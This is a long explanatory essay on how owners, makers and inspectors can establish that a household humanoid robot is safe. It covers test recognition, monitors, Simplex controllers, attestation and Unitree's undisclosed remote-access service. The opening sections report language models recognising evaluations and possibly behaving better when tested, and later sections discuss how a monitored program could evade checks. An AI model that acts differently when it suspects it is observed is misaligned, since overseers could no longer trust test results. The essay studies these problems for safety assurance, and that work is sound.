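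The internal result also needs some caution, because the test prompts and the ordinary ones differed in subject and style as well as in purpose. The test prompts came from a collection designed to measure honesty, and the ordinary ones came from real users' chats. Heidari and colleagues found that randomly chosen scores did not separate the prompts in the same way, which suggests that their own scores captured something specific. But a model can distinguish two kinds of text without behaving worse on either.

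Developers have reported similar gaps in their own models. In about 29% of transcripts from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5% had internal signs only, 0.8% had written signs only and 0.3% had both. Another 9.4% were unclear, and the remaining 83% had no signs. Someone reading only the output would therefore have missed the signs in about six out of seven turns that clearly had them.

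If r in the family's formula were 29%, testers would need only about 40% more trials. But the important rate is how often a model recognises the particular tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, and that could be much higher than this average across a whole set of tests.

Anthropic's later reports don't show the problem going away. The company found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being under evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. In its assessment of Mythos 5, it described the rates of such awareness as significant and noted that the model did not always put its awareness into words. The measurements can also conflict. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the company's report, one measurement suggested that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more than other recent models, and another suggested the opposite.

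Awareness of being tested seems to have had a modest effect on behaviour so far. Anthropic reached that conclusion about Opus 4.8, though it called the trend worth watching. With Opus 4.6, the company suppressed the internal signs of this awareness and repeated its tests. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful requests, thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary tests might have made the model look better than it was. Or suspecting a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real user making the same request. Thezvi says it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is true.

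Public institutes and independent testers have run into the same difficulty. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for Britain's AI Security Institute in simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company. The institute reports that Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 could both tell tests from real use when asked to, though the preview raised the possibility of a test unprompted less often. More encouragingly, none of the models could reliably distinguish the institute's simulated coding sessions from records of real ones. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the model talked about being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that, for this reason, evaluators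 who look for deception now need access to a model's internals.

There seem to be no comparable measurements for robots. The nearest equivalent is a perturbed benchmark, which changes details of familiar test tasks to see whether a robot still succeeds. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, recommends adding one to any evaluation. A robot that fails after small changes has probably come to depend on the test conditions by accident. Even a robot that passes may still respond to some sign of testing that the changes left in place.

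Many of these robot networks started out as models trained on images and text from the web, so they might inherit some ability to tell tests from ordinary use. It is not yet known whether that ability survives further training on movements, or whether it affects how a robot moves. The results from language models are a reason to measure this in robots, but they don't provide a value of r for the family's android.

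### Testing without giving the test away

The most direct remedy is an unannounced test. The family can leave a bag in the hallway on an ordinary day, with no tripod and nobody watching from the doorway. The drives in California worked in much the same way, because conditions on the road didn't match those of the official test. But an unannounced test helps only if it removes the signs the android responds to, and the family doesn't know what those are.

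The family can learn more by comparing announced and unannounced trials. Bruises are too rare for this, but they could measure how fast the android's arm moves near people, or how much distance it keeps. These quantities vary a little with every load, so a consistent difference between the two kinds of trial might show up within weeks. That would be evidence of test recognition even if nobody had been hurt. Finding no difference would rule out test recognition only for the signs of a test they had varied and the behaviour they had measured.

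Unannounced trials are least useful for the most serious injuries, because a household can't stage a realistic emergency without creating some of the danger. A family shouldn't put a real toddler in the android's path, so it has to use a doll, and a good vision system can tell a doll from a child. Software testers have an advantage because they can copy the text of real work almost exactly.

A family can watch the android's ordinary work instead of staging tests. If a camera records every hour of that work, the android can't use the camera to tell when it is being tested. An android that behaves well only on camera will then behave well for as long as the family keeps the camera running. Similarly, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, Anthropic responded to the uncertainty about Opus 4.8 with a period of pilot use inside the company.

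However, the family finds out about dangerous behaviour only after it has put somebody at risk. They also have to accept constant filming at home. The evidence still builds up slowly, because the rule of three applies here too.

Few families would watch every recording, but they can record everything and review a random sample afterwards. The android can't behave better in the sampled recordings, because the family chooses them after it has done the work. In the formula, r is therefore zero for the review. If the android comes dangerously close to someone's head in one load out of a hundred, the family has about a 95% chance of finding an example by reviewing 300 loads. That would take ten months if they reviewed every load, or eight years if they reviewed a random tenth. If they relied on staged tests instead and the android recognised 99% of them, they would need about 30,000 tests for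 the same chance.

Checking a random sample of recordings works best for finding things that people in the house would otherwise overlook, such as near misses, visits to a forbidden room or a pan left on the stove. The recordings have to come from a separate camera, because the program that the family is trying to check writes the android's own log. The camera also has to cover the places where something could go wrong, since a random sample of kitchen footage won't show what happens on the stairs.

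## What an operator can control without changing the program

No evidence the family can gather rules out a dangerous fault in the android's program, but they can limit the harm such a fault could do by deciding where the android works and what it can reach. Parts of its body may also limit its actions, whatever the program commands.

### The family's remaining powers

The family chooses the android's chores, the rooms it works in and who else is there. They can also watch it, stop it and send it back.

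Choosing who is present may be the most useful of these powers. If an android bruises people only when a small child is in the kitchen, the family can prevent the bruises by running the dishwasher after the child's bedtime, even if nobody learns what caused them. An android that works only while everyone is out can't bruise anybody, but it can still cause damage, such as flooding the kitchen.

The family can enforce such a rule more reliably with a locked door than with a no-go zone in the app, because the no-go zone depends on the program they are unsure about. A locked door works whatever the program does, provided the android has no key and isn't strong enough to break it down.

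Supervision works best against dangers that develop slowly. A parent can easily press a button to stop an android that is carrying a hot pan towards the playroom. But if the parent needs one second to notice trouble and press the button, an arm moving at one metre per second will travel a metre before it stops, so the button won't prevent a sudden blow.

A stop button helps only if it still works when the program fails. If the button sends a signal to the program, which then halts the motors, a fault in the program can disable the button too. A switch that physically cuts power to the motors avoids this. Even without such a switch, a battery that lasts four hours limits how long the android can misbehave, as long as the family can switch off the socket where it charges.

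Returning the android ends the danger to the household, but the family can't inspect or erase its memory, so whatever it has recorded in their home leaves with it.

### Faults the family can't repair

Suppose the family discovers that the android sometimes steps on a doll at dusk. Until the maker repairs the program, they can try to avoid the situations in which it fails.

How well an operator can avoid a fault by controlling the inputs depends on how precisely the operator knows what triggers it. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Nobody could alter the circuits in chips already sold, but engineers worked out exactly which divisors were at risk. They wrote software that checked for these divisors and, when it found one, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This left the answer unchanged and avoided the faulty part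 of the circuit. Intel also offered to replace the chips.

The family has no such description of the android's fault. Dusk may matter because the light is dim, because the shadows are long, or because the android has been working all day and its motors are warm. Turning on the lamps would help only with the first two. A cautious family would therefore stop using the android near the child from mid-afternoon onwards, even if they think that is earlier than necessary.

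They would also have to treat the new arrangement as untested, because clean loads from before they found the fault don't show that the lamps cure it. To put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in this arrangement, they would need about 300 trials with the lamps on and no failure, including trials in the conditions in which the android failed before.

A workaround that relies on memory will eventually fail because somebody forgets it, so a lamp with a light sensor is better than a note on the fridge reminding people to switch the lamp on. Every workaround also makes the android less useful, and a family that already has five may reasonably decide to return it after a sixth fault.

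If the maker repairs the fault, the update may also change other behaviour. If the maker has gone out of business, the family has to keep using the workaround for as long as they own the android.

### Limits built into the body

Some protections limit what the android can do no matter how its program behaves. To judge them, an engineer needs to know how much force a person can safely take.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits on contact force in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, adopted them. A robot may press on a person's chest with up to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and may strike it briefly with up to twice that force. It may press on the face with up to 65 newtons, but may not strike the head at all. Separate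 pressure limits cover sharp edges, which concentrate force on a small area. The limits are meant for adults at work, so a home with a toddler would need lower ones.

The simplest protection is a motor too weak to exceed the chest limit of 140 newtons. Arms limited to that force could lift about 14 kg, enough for dishes and most laundry. But NEO can lift 70 kg, which takes nearly 690 newtons, about five times the limit. A buyer who wants the android to move furniture has to accept motors that could injure someone, and needs another way to limit their force.

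Even with weak motors, a light arm that has had time to speed up can hit harder than the motors can push, so the android needs a limit on speed as well as force.

A mechanical stop is a block that prevents a joint from turning past a certain angle. Stops at the shoulders could keep the android's hands below 1.2 metres, too low to reach a standing adult's face. They would not protect a toddler, whose face is well below that height, and they would prevent the android from reaching the upper cupboards.

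A safety function can also be electronic. A separate processor with its own sensors measures a joint's speed and brakes the joint if the speed exceeds a limit. *ISO 13849-1*, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades such functions from a to e by how often they fail dangerously, meaning they would not work if needed. Level d covers rates from one dangerous failure in 10 million hours to one in a million hours. Mantis Robotics (2026) claims 47 safety functions at this level for its MR-1, an industrial arm that moves at up to 10 metres per second without a fence.

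A speed limiter has few parts and does one thing, so engineers can calculate its failure rate instead of waiting for failures. They use the known failure rates of its components and how often it checks itself. They can't calculate a large trained network's failure rate this way.

An independent safety function can greatly reduce the testing a household needs. Suppose the android would seriously injure someone once in 1,000 hours without protection, and its safety function fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a serious injury happens once in 10 million hours, which is the family's limit. By the rule of three, supporting the injury rate takes 3,000 hours in which the safety function never has to step in, or about two years at four hours a day. Supporting the safety function's failure rate takes 30,000 successful trials, which a test bench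 could run in three and a half days at one every ten seconds. Testing a single android as a whole to the same limit would take 20,500 years at four hours a day.

The multiplication is valid only if the safety function is no more likely to fail when the program fails than at other times. If both use the same camera, a smear on the lens can cause both to fail. The table applies this test to the protections the family might rely on.

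| Protection | What it relies on | Could a fault in the main program defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| No-go zone or stop command in the app | Software in the android, and a radio link | Probably |
| Switch that cuts power to the motors | Wiring | No, but a standing android may fall |
| Weak motors | Motors and gears | No |
| Mechanical stop | A solid block in the joint | No, unless the motors can break it |
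| Separate speed or force limiter | Its own processor and sensors | Only through parts or software they share |
| Stair gate or locked cupboard | The family's own fittings | Only if the android can open it |

A limiter with its own processor still depends on the main program if one faulty software update can change the limits on both.

### A simple controller that takes over

A speed limiter can only slow the android down. When the safe response is more complicated, a second, simpler program can take control.

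*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces this idea with two programs for sorting a list: a slow one that its developers have proved correct, and a fast one that nobody has been able to verify. A small verified component allows the fast program only to rearrange the items, not to add, delete or change any. It then checks whether the result is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final result is always correct.

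A robot's commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a movement is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture avoids this problem by checking only whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If it might not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise it lets the complex controller continue.

Suppose the android is walking towards the top of a staircase at one metre per second. Its complex controller is a trained network, and its simple controller can only bring it to a halt, slowing it by one metre per second every second. From walking speed, that takes half a metre. A monitor checks ten commands a second and keeps an extra 20 cm as a margin, so at this speed it must never let the android get closer than 70 cm to the edge. A takeover then goes as follows:

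1. The android is 80 cm from the edge, and the network commands another tenth of a second at the same speed. That would leave the android 70 cm away, where the simple controller could still stop it, so the monitor allows the command.
2. The network commands the same thing again. The android would end up 60 cm from the edge, which is too close, so the monitor rejects the command before it reaches the motors.
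3. The simple controller takes over at 70 cm and slows the android down. One second later it stands still, 20 cm from the edge.
4. The network keeps proposing commands. The monitor gives it back control when it proposes one from which the simple controller could still recover, such as turning away from the stairs.

The takeover was unnecessary if the network was about to stop by itself, but the monitor doesn't have to predict that. It also needs no access to the network's weights, so an engineer can verify the monitor and the simple controller without understanding the network. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the combination as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of the other.

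The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight software is complex and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747, which Sha says had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older methods can handle.

Sha says engineers must verify that the complex program cannot corrupt the simple controller or the monitor, that the simple controller runs in time, and that it works despite any fault the design is supposed to tolerate. Engineers can meet the first condition by building the simple controller directly into a chip's circuits, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a system that instead runs normal and secure control in separate environments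 on one modern processor. This is cheaper than adding a second computer, but both environments still share a chip.

Damage to the robot's body can also invalidate the design. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a machine responds to commands, so that the original simple controller no longer works. In the staircase example, a worn foot or a wet floor could give the android less grip than the verification assumed. If it can then slow by only 0.6 metres per second every second, it needs 83 cm to stop and goes over the edge.

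The family can't install any of this in a sealed android. The maker has to build it in, and the family has to find out from someone else whether it did. The family can still change the house, for example by putting a gate across the stairs.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program before it breaks a rule. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation.

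"Never enters the study" is a safety property because the android breaks the rule at a specific moment, when it crosses the threshold. "Eventually finishes the dishes" is not a safety property because the android could always wash them later, so there is never a moment when a monitor should step in.

A monitor that can only stop the android also can't make it complete anything. Schneider gives the example of a shop that takes a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the shop from doing anything else until it has delivered, but the shop can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor could forbid the android from doing anything else after lighting the stove until it has turned the stove off, but an android that froze in front of the lit stove would be obeying that rule.

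Adding a deadline doesn't solve this. If the android must turn off the stove within ten minutes, it violates the rule at a definite moment, but stopping the android can't prevent the violation because the deadline will still pass. Schneider therefore concludes that a monitor can't enforce every safety property. Basin et al. (2012) refine his account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A family worried about the stove would do better to buy one that switches itself off.

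An operator can't check some rules by watching a single run. Suppose the android must not reveal anything about the family's habits, and it sends the maker a battery report at 9:15. Whether the timing reveals something depends on when the android would have sent the report if the family had got up later, and a monitor records only what happened. The monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing reports only at noon, but that would also block harmless reports.

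The monitor must also detect every relevant action and be able to stop it, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitor. When a household adds several monitors that each work by stopping the android, the android has to obey all of their rules.

### The dispute over ethical governors

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their theorems about checking robots rule out "ethical governors", which are meant to keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs. If the theorems ruled out monitors in general, they would undermine much of the protection described so far.

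The term comes from work on autonomous weapons. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate component that checks proposed uses of force against constraints its designers write in logical form. If it intervenes, it notifies the planning software so the robot can make a new plan, and warns the operator of a possible violation.

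Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann define an ethical governor differently from Arkin, as a means of verifying that given robots' interactions are always ethical. Their theorems apply to that task because it requires a correct answer about everything a robot's program might do. Arkin's governor only has to evaluate the action the robot is about to take.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider explain in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that a monitor waits until a program is about to do something forbidden and then intervenes, so it doesn't have to work out in advance whether the program ever will. For the android described earlier, which starts hitting people if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the monitor doesn't have to settle the conjecture. It blocks the blow if the program ever commands one.

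An android that waits for a verifier's verdict before misbehaving poses no special difficulty for a monitor either, because the monitor never gives a final verdict and checks the android's commands for as long as the android runs.

In the theorem about instructions between robots, which concerns a single action, the sending android can prove the checker wrong only because the checker has to answer before the android has chosen. A governor placed between the android and its radio receives the instruction after the android has chosen it. The android may be able to predict that the governor will block "go left", but it can't change the message after the governor has read it.

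The theorems don't rule out a governor that blocks individual actions under a rule it can check. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen are still right that nobody should expect a governor to guarantee ethical conduct in general, but mainly for reasons other than the theorems. Many moral duties require action, such as fetching help for a person who has fallen, and a component that only blocks actions can't enforce them. A governor also has to identify what its rule applies to. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish monitors that lack the computing power to prevent a violation from monitors that can't observe the relevant events. A household governor that can't tell a child from a doll has the second problem, which a faster processor wouldn't fix.

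Blocking an action at the last moment can also leave a job half done, a problem an engineer avoids by finding the fault before the program runs. If the governor stops the android from setting a hot pan down beside the toddler, the android is still holding the pan near the child. The governor has to intervene while a safe alternative exists. In Simplex, the monitor does this by checking that the simple controller can still recover.

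### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Most of these protections work by stopping the robot. For an industrial arm bolted to the floor, that usually means cutting the power and applying the brakes, and the arm then stays where it is. But a humanoid that loses power while standing may fall over.

The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops. For a 60 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, this is

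60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules.

An 11 kg weight dropped from five metres has about the same energy. The robot's centre of mass ends up slightly above the floor, so the actual energy is a little lower, perhaps 470 joules. If the robot is 1.8 metres tall, evenly built and falls stiffly, its head hits the floor at about seven metres per second.

A person underneath would absorb only some of that energy. But if their chest absorbed a tenth of it, 53 joules, over five centimetres, the average force would be 1,060 newtons, nearly four times the limit for a brief blow. The family's android weighs 30 kg and is a little shorter, so its fall would release about 250 joules. The same calculation gives about 500 newtons, still well over the limit.

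Weak motors don't make a robot's fall less harmful, because the energy comes from gravity. They may also make falls more likely, since a robot that is about to topple often has to take a quick, forceful step to stay upright. A strict speed limit on the legs could prevent that step. Limits on force and speed that are sensible for the arms can therefore make the robot more dangerous when applied to the legs.

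A robot that breaks the rule "never falls on anyone" does so at an identifiable moment, but a monitor can't enforce the rule by halting the program, because gravity keeps acting after the program stops. A monitor can't enforce a deadline this way either, because time keeps passing.

One alternative is to stop the android's arms and let it keep balancing. This keeps it upright, but the balancing software is then part of the safety function, and that software may well belong to the learned program that the stop was supposed to guard against. Another is to have a separate, simple controller lower the android into a crouch before cutting the power. A stiff android 1.8 metres tall that starts with a five-degree lean hits the floor in about 1.3 seconds, so a crouch that takes two seconds has to start before the android begins to fall.

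ISO is still preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need power to stay balanced. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), its working group found it hard to agree on what counts as a humanoid, since designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. The group chose instead to cover any industrial mobile robot that can fall over when it loses power, including four-legged robots and some on wheels. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and by February 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries had joined. The group aims to publish the standard in about May 2028.

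Humanoids may be working among people before then. In October 2026, Koetsier expected them to leave their safety cages within 18 months and reported that the standards for this were far from ready. The new standard is for industrial robots, so it won't directly cover an android in a family's kitchen. ISO has a separate standard for service robots, ISO 13482, and the working group is trying not to overlap with it.

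In the meantime, the family can keep small children at least two metres away, a little more than the android's height, whenever it is standing. They can also have it sit or lie down before they switch it off.

### Harm that takes no force

An android can do harm without exceeding a limit on force or speed. It can unlock the front door for a burglar, hand a grandparent the wrong tablets, or send recordings of the family's conversations to a stranger.

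*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards, and social or ethical questions.

The family can still apply what Schneider calls the principle of least privilege, which is to give each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. An android that unloads the dishwasher doesn't need a door key, the alarm code or anyone's bank password. Withholding these protects the family however the android's program behaves, although each one they withhold also rules out some chores.

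Medicine needs a more selective barrier. Sha describes a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button. Too much could kill them, and nobody can verify what a patient will do, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A locked dispenser at home could apply the same principle to the android by releasing one scheduled dose and staying locked until the next is due. This prevents an overdose from that dispenser, but the android could still give the tablets to the wrong person, because the dispenser can't detect who swallows them.

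Recordings are the hardest to contain. One of Schneider's examples is a monitor that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. It needs only two states, one before the first file is read and one after. The equivalent rule for the android would forbid it to transmit anything once it has used its cameras. But the android uses its cameras to walk, so the rule would cut it off from the maker's updates and remote employees almost as soon as it began walking.

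A looser rule could allow transmissions to the maker and block all others, and the family could try to enforce it with their own router. Schneider warns that such a rule works only if it covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. This android's 5G connection bypasses the router. Even if the family could block that connection too, they couldn't tell whether an encrypted transmission to the maker contained a battery reading or an evening's conversation. They can keep the android out of rooms where they want privacy. If it has a switch that disconnects the cameras, microphones and radio as well as the motors, they can also cut its power when they aren't using it.

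## Evidence from makers, inspectors and regulators

The family can't read the android's program, but its maker can, and the maker can let other people read it too. Suppose the android comes with a certificate in which an inspection company states that it won't strike anyone hard enough to bruise. The certificate could save the family years of testing, but only if they have good reason to believe five things:

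1. The inspector had enough access to check the claim.
2. The inspector was competent to check it.
3. The inspector was independent enough of the maker to report bad news.
4. The inspector checked the claim that the family cares about.
5. The inspector examined the same program that runs in their android.

If the family is 90% sure of each of the five, and the five are independent, they should be only 59% sure that all five hold. If one is false, the android may still be safe, but the certificate is no longer a good reason to think so.

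In February 2026 the inspection company SGS confirmed that a series of robot arms from the Chinese maker DOBOT met the cybersecurity requirements of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1:2025. SGS assessed the arms at its own specialist laboratory, including their access control, secure communication and software updates. SGS says its team also worked closely with DOBOT to find weaknesses and refine the design. This probably made the arms more secure, but it means the inspectors judged a design they had helped to improve.

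The certificate is also limited to the cybersecurity parts of ISO 10218-1, so it does not show how hard the arm can hit someone. DOBOT lists separate certificates for that under ISO 13849 and ISO/TS 15066.

### Fingerprints and signed updates

A buyer can often judge an inspector's competence and independence by reputation, but reputation can't show which program a particular robot is running. To identify the program, engineers use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single weight in the robot's network would change the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

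An inspector can publish the fingerprint of the program they examined without publishing the program itself. They have to compute the fingerprint from the compiled program that the machine runs, because a compiler can add malicious code that isn't in the source code, as Thompson's did.

Makers use the same fingerprints to protect software updates:

1. The maker computes the fingerprint of the new program and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the maker holds.
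2. It sends the program and the signature to the android.
3. The android computes the fingerprint for itself and uses a matching public key, stored in its hardware, to check the signature.
4. It installs the program only if the signature is valid and the version is newer than the one it already has. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known fault.

A valid signature shows that somebody with the maker's key approved the update, but not that the update is safe or that any inspector has seen it. Anyone who steals the key can also sign updates.

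### Remote attestation

With attestation, the family could find out which program the android has started. The android needs a security chip that holds its own private key and a register, a small piece of memory that software can add to but can't overwrite. The check works like this:

1. When the android starts, a small program that nobody can alter runs first. It computes the fingerprint of the next piece of software and records it in the register before letting that software run.
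2. Each piece does the same for the one after it. If r is the register's current value, m is the new fingerprint and H is the hash function, the register changes to H(r, m). Its final value therefore depends on every piece of software and on their order.
3. The family's phone sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the register's value and returns both.
5. The phone checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It then compares the register's value with the one that the inspector published.

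The random number prevents the android from replaying an answer it gave before an update. The phone app should come from the inspector or another outsider, since the maker's app could show a green tick whatever response the chip sent.

Even when all of this works, it shows only what the android loaded when it started. If an intruder exploits a fault an hour later and alters the program in memory, the register still holds the old value. The register also doesn't cover any processor that nobody measured, such as a controller inside the hand, and it doesn't show what a remote employee will tell the android to do. The android might also pass the random number to another machine running the approved program, and the family wouldn't know unless they could tell whether the chip that answered was the one inside their android.

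The family also has to trust the chip. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that observed traffic between server processors and their memory. In some cases they recovered the processors' secret attestation keys, and anyone with such a key can sign a false statement about which program is running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which is difficult for a stranger on the internet to get, but a robot's maker has it for every android before it is sold.

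If the attestation is genuine, the family knows which program they have. Somebody must also have found out how that program behaves, because an android with a dangerous fault in its approved program would still pass the check every morning.

### Proving a test result without revealing the program

An inspector might never see the program at all. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues describe how a developer can prove that a model with secret weights achieved a stated test result. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For the android, it could work as follows:

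1. The maker publishes a fingerprint of the network's weights, mixed with a secret random number so that nobody can test guesses about them.
2. The inspector then chooses the test images. Choosing them after the fingerprint is public prevents the maker from retraining the network to suit the test.
3. The maker runs the network on the images and produces a proof that weights with that fingerprint gave those answers.
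4. The inspector checks the proof, which takes far less computation than producing it, and works out the score.

The difficulty is that proofs take a long time to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) can prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports proofs up to six times faster than those of an earlier general-purpose system.

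Taking 15 minutes to prove one run of a network is acceptable for one important answer, but a robot's network runs constantly. If the android makes ten decisions a second and takes ten minutes to unload the dishwasher, it runs its network 6,000 times per load. Proving one load would take about two months on one machine, and proving the 3,000 loads needed for the dishwasher claim would take more than 500 years. With a network a hundredth of the size, it might still take five years. The maker would also have to prove that its simulator ran correctly, because what the android sees depends on what it has just done.

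Another option, which takes less computation, is to run the test inside a processor that keeps its contents secret and can attest to what it ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on one of Meta's Llama models. The model's owner and the auditor don't have to show each other their files. But the result is only as trustworthy as the processor, and *TEE.fail* was an attack on processors of this kind.

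Either method can show that the maker didn't invent the score, but it doesn't make the test any better. If the tests include no toddlers, or the network detects that it is being tested, the score will be misleading even if the proof is flawless.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Fingerprints identify exactly which program was tested, and therefore when the test results stop applying. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, by the Czech research institute CIIRC CTU, notes that remote updates are now standard in humanoids, so this matters for most of them. The table compares three ways a maker could handle changes.

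| Program | What attestation can establish | What happens to earlier test results |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at sale | The android started the program that the inspector examined | They still apply in the same conditions |
| Updated by the maker | Which version the android started | They apply to the old version and to any part that hasn't changed |
| Learns in use | Which program the android started learning from | They become less relevant by an unknown amount |

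Evidence is easiest to gather about a frozen program, because every hour without an injury adds to the same record. But the program also keeps every fault it had when it was sold, including weaknesses that intruders discover later. The android's behaviour can still change, because it keeps storing maps, faces and habits.

Suppose instead that the maker updates the program every month. At one load a day, the family sees about 30 loads per version. If none of them causes a bruise, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the chance of a bruise per load, which is a hundred times too high for the dishwasher claim. If the family keeps a separate record for each version, the limit never falls below about 10%.

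A fleet of 10,000 androids, each working four hours a day, would need about a week to support the claim that they cause at most one bruise in 100,000 hours, so the test could finish before the next update. (A maker could also install each update in some homes first, though the people in those homes would then bear more of the risk.) But the same fleet would need two years to support the limit on serious injuries, and the maker would replace the program about two dozen times in that period.

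The maker can preserve more evidence by keeping the parts separate. If the speed limiter has its own processor and its own fingerprint, an update to the walking network doesn't change that fingerprint, and the 30,000 bench trials of the limiter still count. They count only if the limiter's job is also unchanged. An update that makes the android run, for example, could require more braking than the trials tested.

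An android that learns in each home is the hardest case. After a month, 1,000 such androids are running 1,000 different programs, so a clean record in one home is weaker evidence about another. No inspector has examined any of these programs in its current form, but an inspector can examine the learning method and the limits on what it may change, and can ask the maker to prevent it from changing the safety functions. NEO seems closer to the kind of android that its maker updates, since its owners' sessions train a shared model at 1X.

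### Remote access that owners didn't know about

People can own a robot without knowing that its program lets others control it. In 2021, Unitree, a Chinese maker of legged robots, launched the Go1, a robot dog sold to consumers. Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found that it contained a remote access service that started whenever the robot did. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the formal disclosure by the security group AHA!, Unitree or anyone else with a valid key could use the service to take complete control of the robot. The robot's documentation did not disclose the service, and Unitree did not ask owners to accept or refuse it.

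Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found a certain public web interface could see where Go1 robots were and, if a robot was online, watch live video from its cameras without logging in.

Unitree accepted that there was a security problem but rejected the word "backdoor". In a statement published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said the service was meant to let customers control their robots remotely, and that hackers had illegally obtained a key held by an outside cloud provider. It said it had not hidden the service, because customers could log in to the robot and see the files, and that an online service agreement mentioned the risks. It also said the Go1 was offline unless its owner connected it, and that later models had never used the service.

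The two accounts differ mainly on intent and on what counts as telling people. Unitree could have mentioned the service in an online agreement and still left it out of the robot's documentation. Nobody disputes that the service could give outsiders control of the robot and its video. Unitree said that intruders used the key to change programs inside customers' machines, so a customer might have tested a different program from the one the robot later ran.

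The service began in October 2021. The researchers publicly reported their suspicions to Unitree in December 2023 and published their findings in March 2025. Unitree disabled the key within days and says it shut the service down on 29 March. The problem took this long to come to light even though an owner could open the robot's files, which the researchers could not have done with a sealed android.

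Attestation wouldn't have helped either. Unitree had installed the service as part of the robot's software, so a check would have confirmed that the robot was running the right program. Somebody had to read the program and ask what the service was for.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that a Unitree G1 humanoid sent data about its condition and surroundings to servers in China every 300 seconds without its user's knowledge. The researchers also allege that the robot sends audio and video. Unitree denies collecting private data without permission. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said that its robots are offline by default, and that if a customer connects one, basic information such as its serial number and health status may go to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country. A year later,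 humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* still described the questions as open.

### What European law requires

Regulators can demand access that families could not negotiate. The most relevant law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It lets national authorities ask for a machine's source code when they need it to check that the machine complies. But it defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. Read literally, this definition excludes the weights of a trained network.

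The Regulation contains several rules that would help the family:

- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and make this information easy to get at all times.
- It must keep evidence of any change to its software.
- Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the maker must supply any special equipment they need to do so.
- If the machine's behaviour is "self-evolving", its control system must keep it within its defined task and space.
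- Neither the machine nor its operator may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

These rules do not require attestation. An android could satisfy the duty to identify its software by displaying a version number, and the family would have to trust that the number was correct. The machine must also keep a record of each new version of its safety software for five years and, if it is self-evolving, of its safety-related decisions for one year. But these records exist only so that the maker can prove compliance when an authority asks, and the Regulation gives the family no right to read them.

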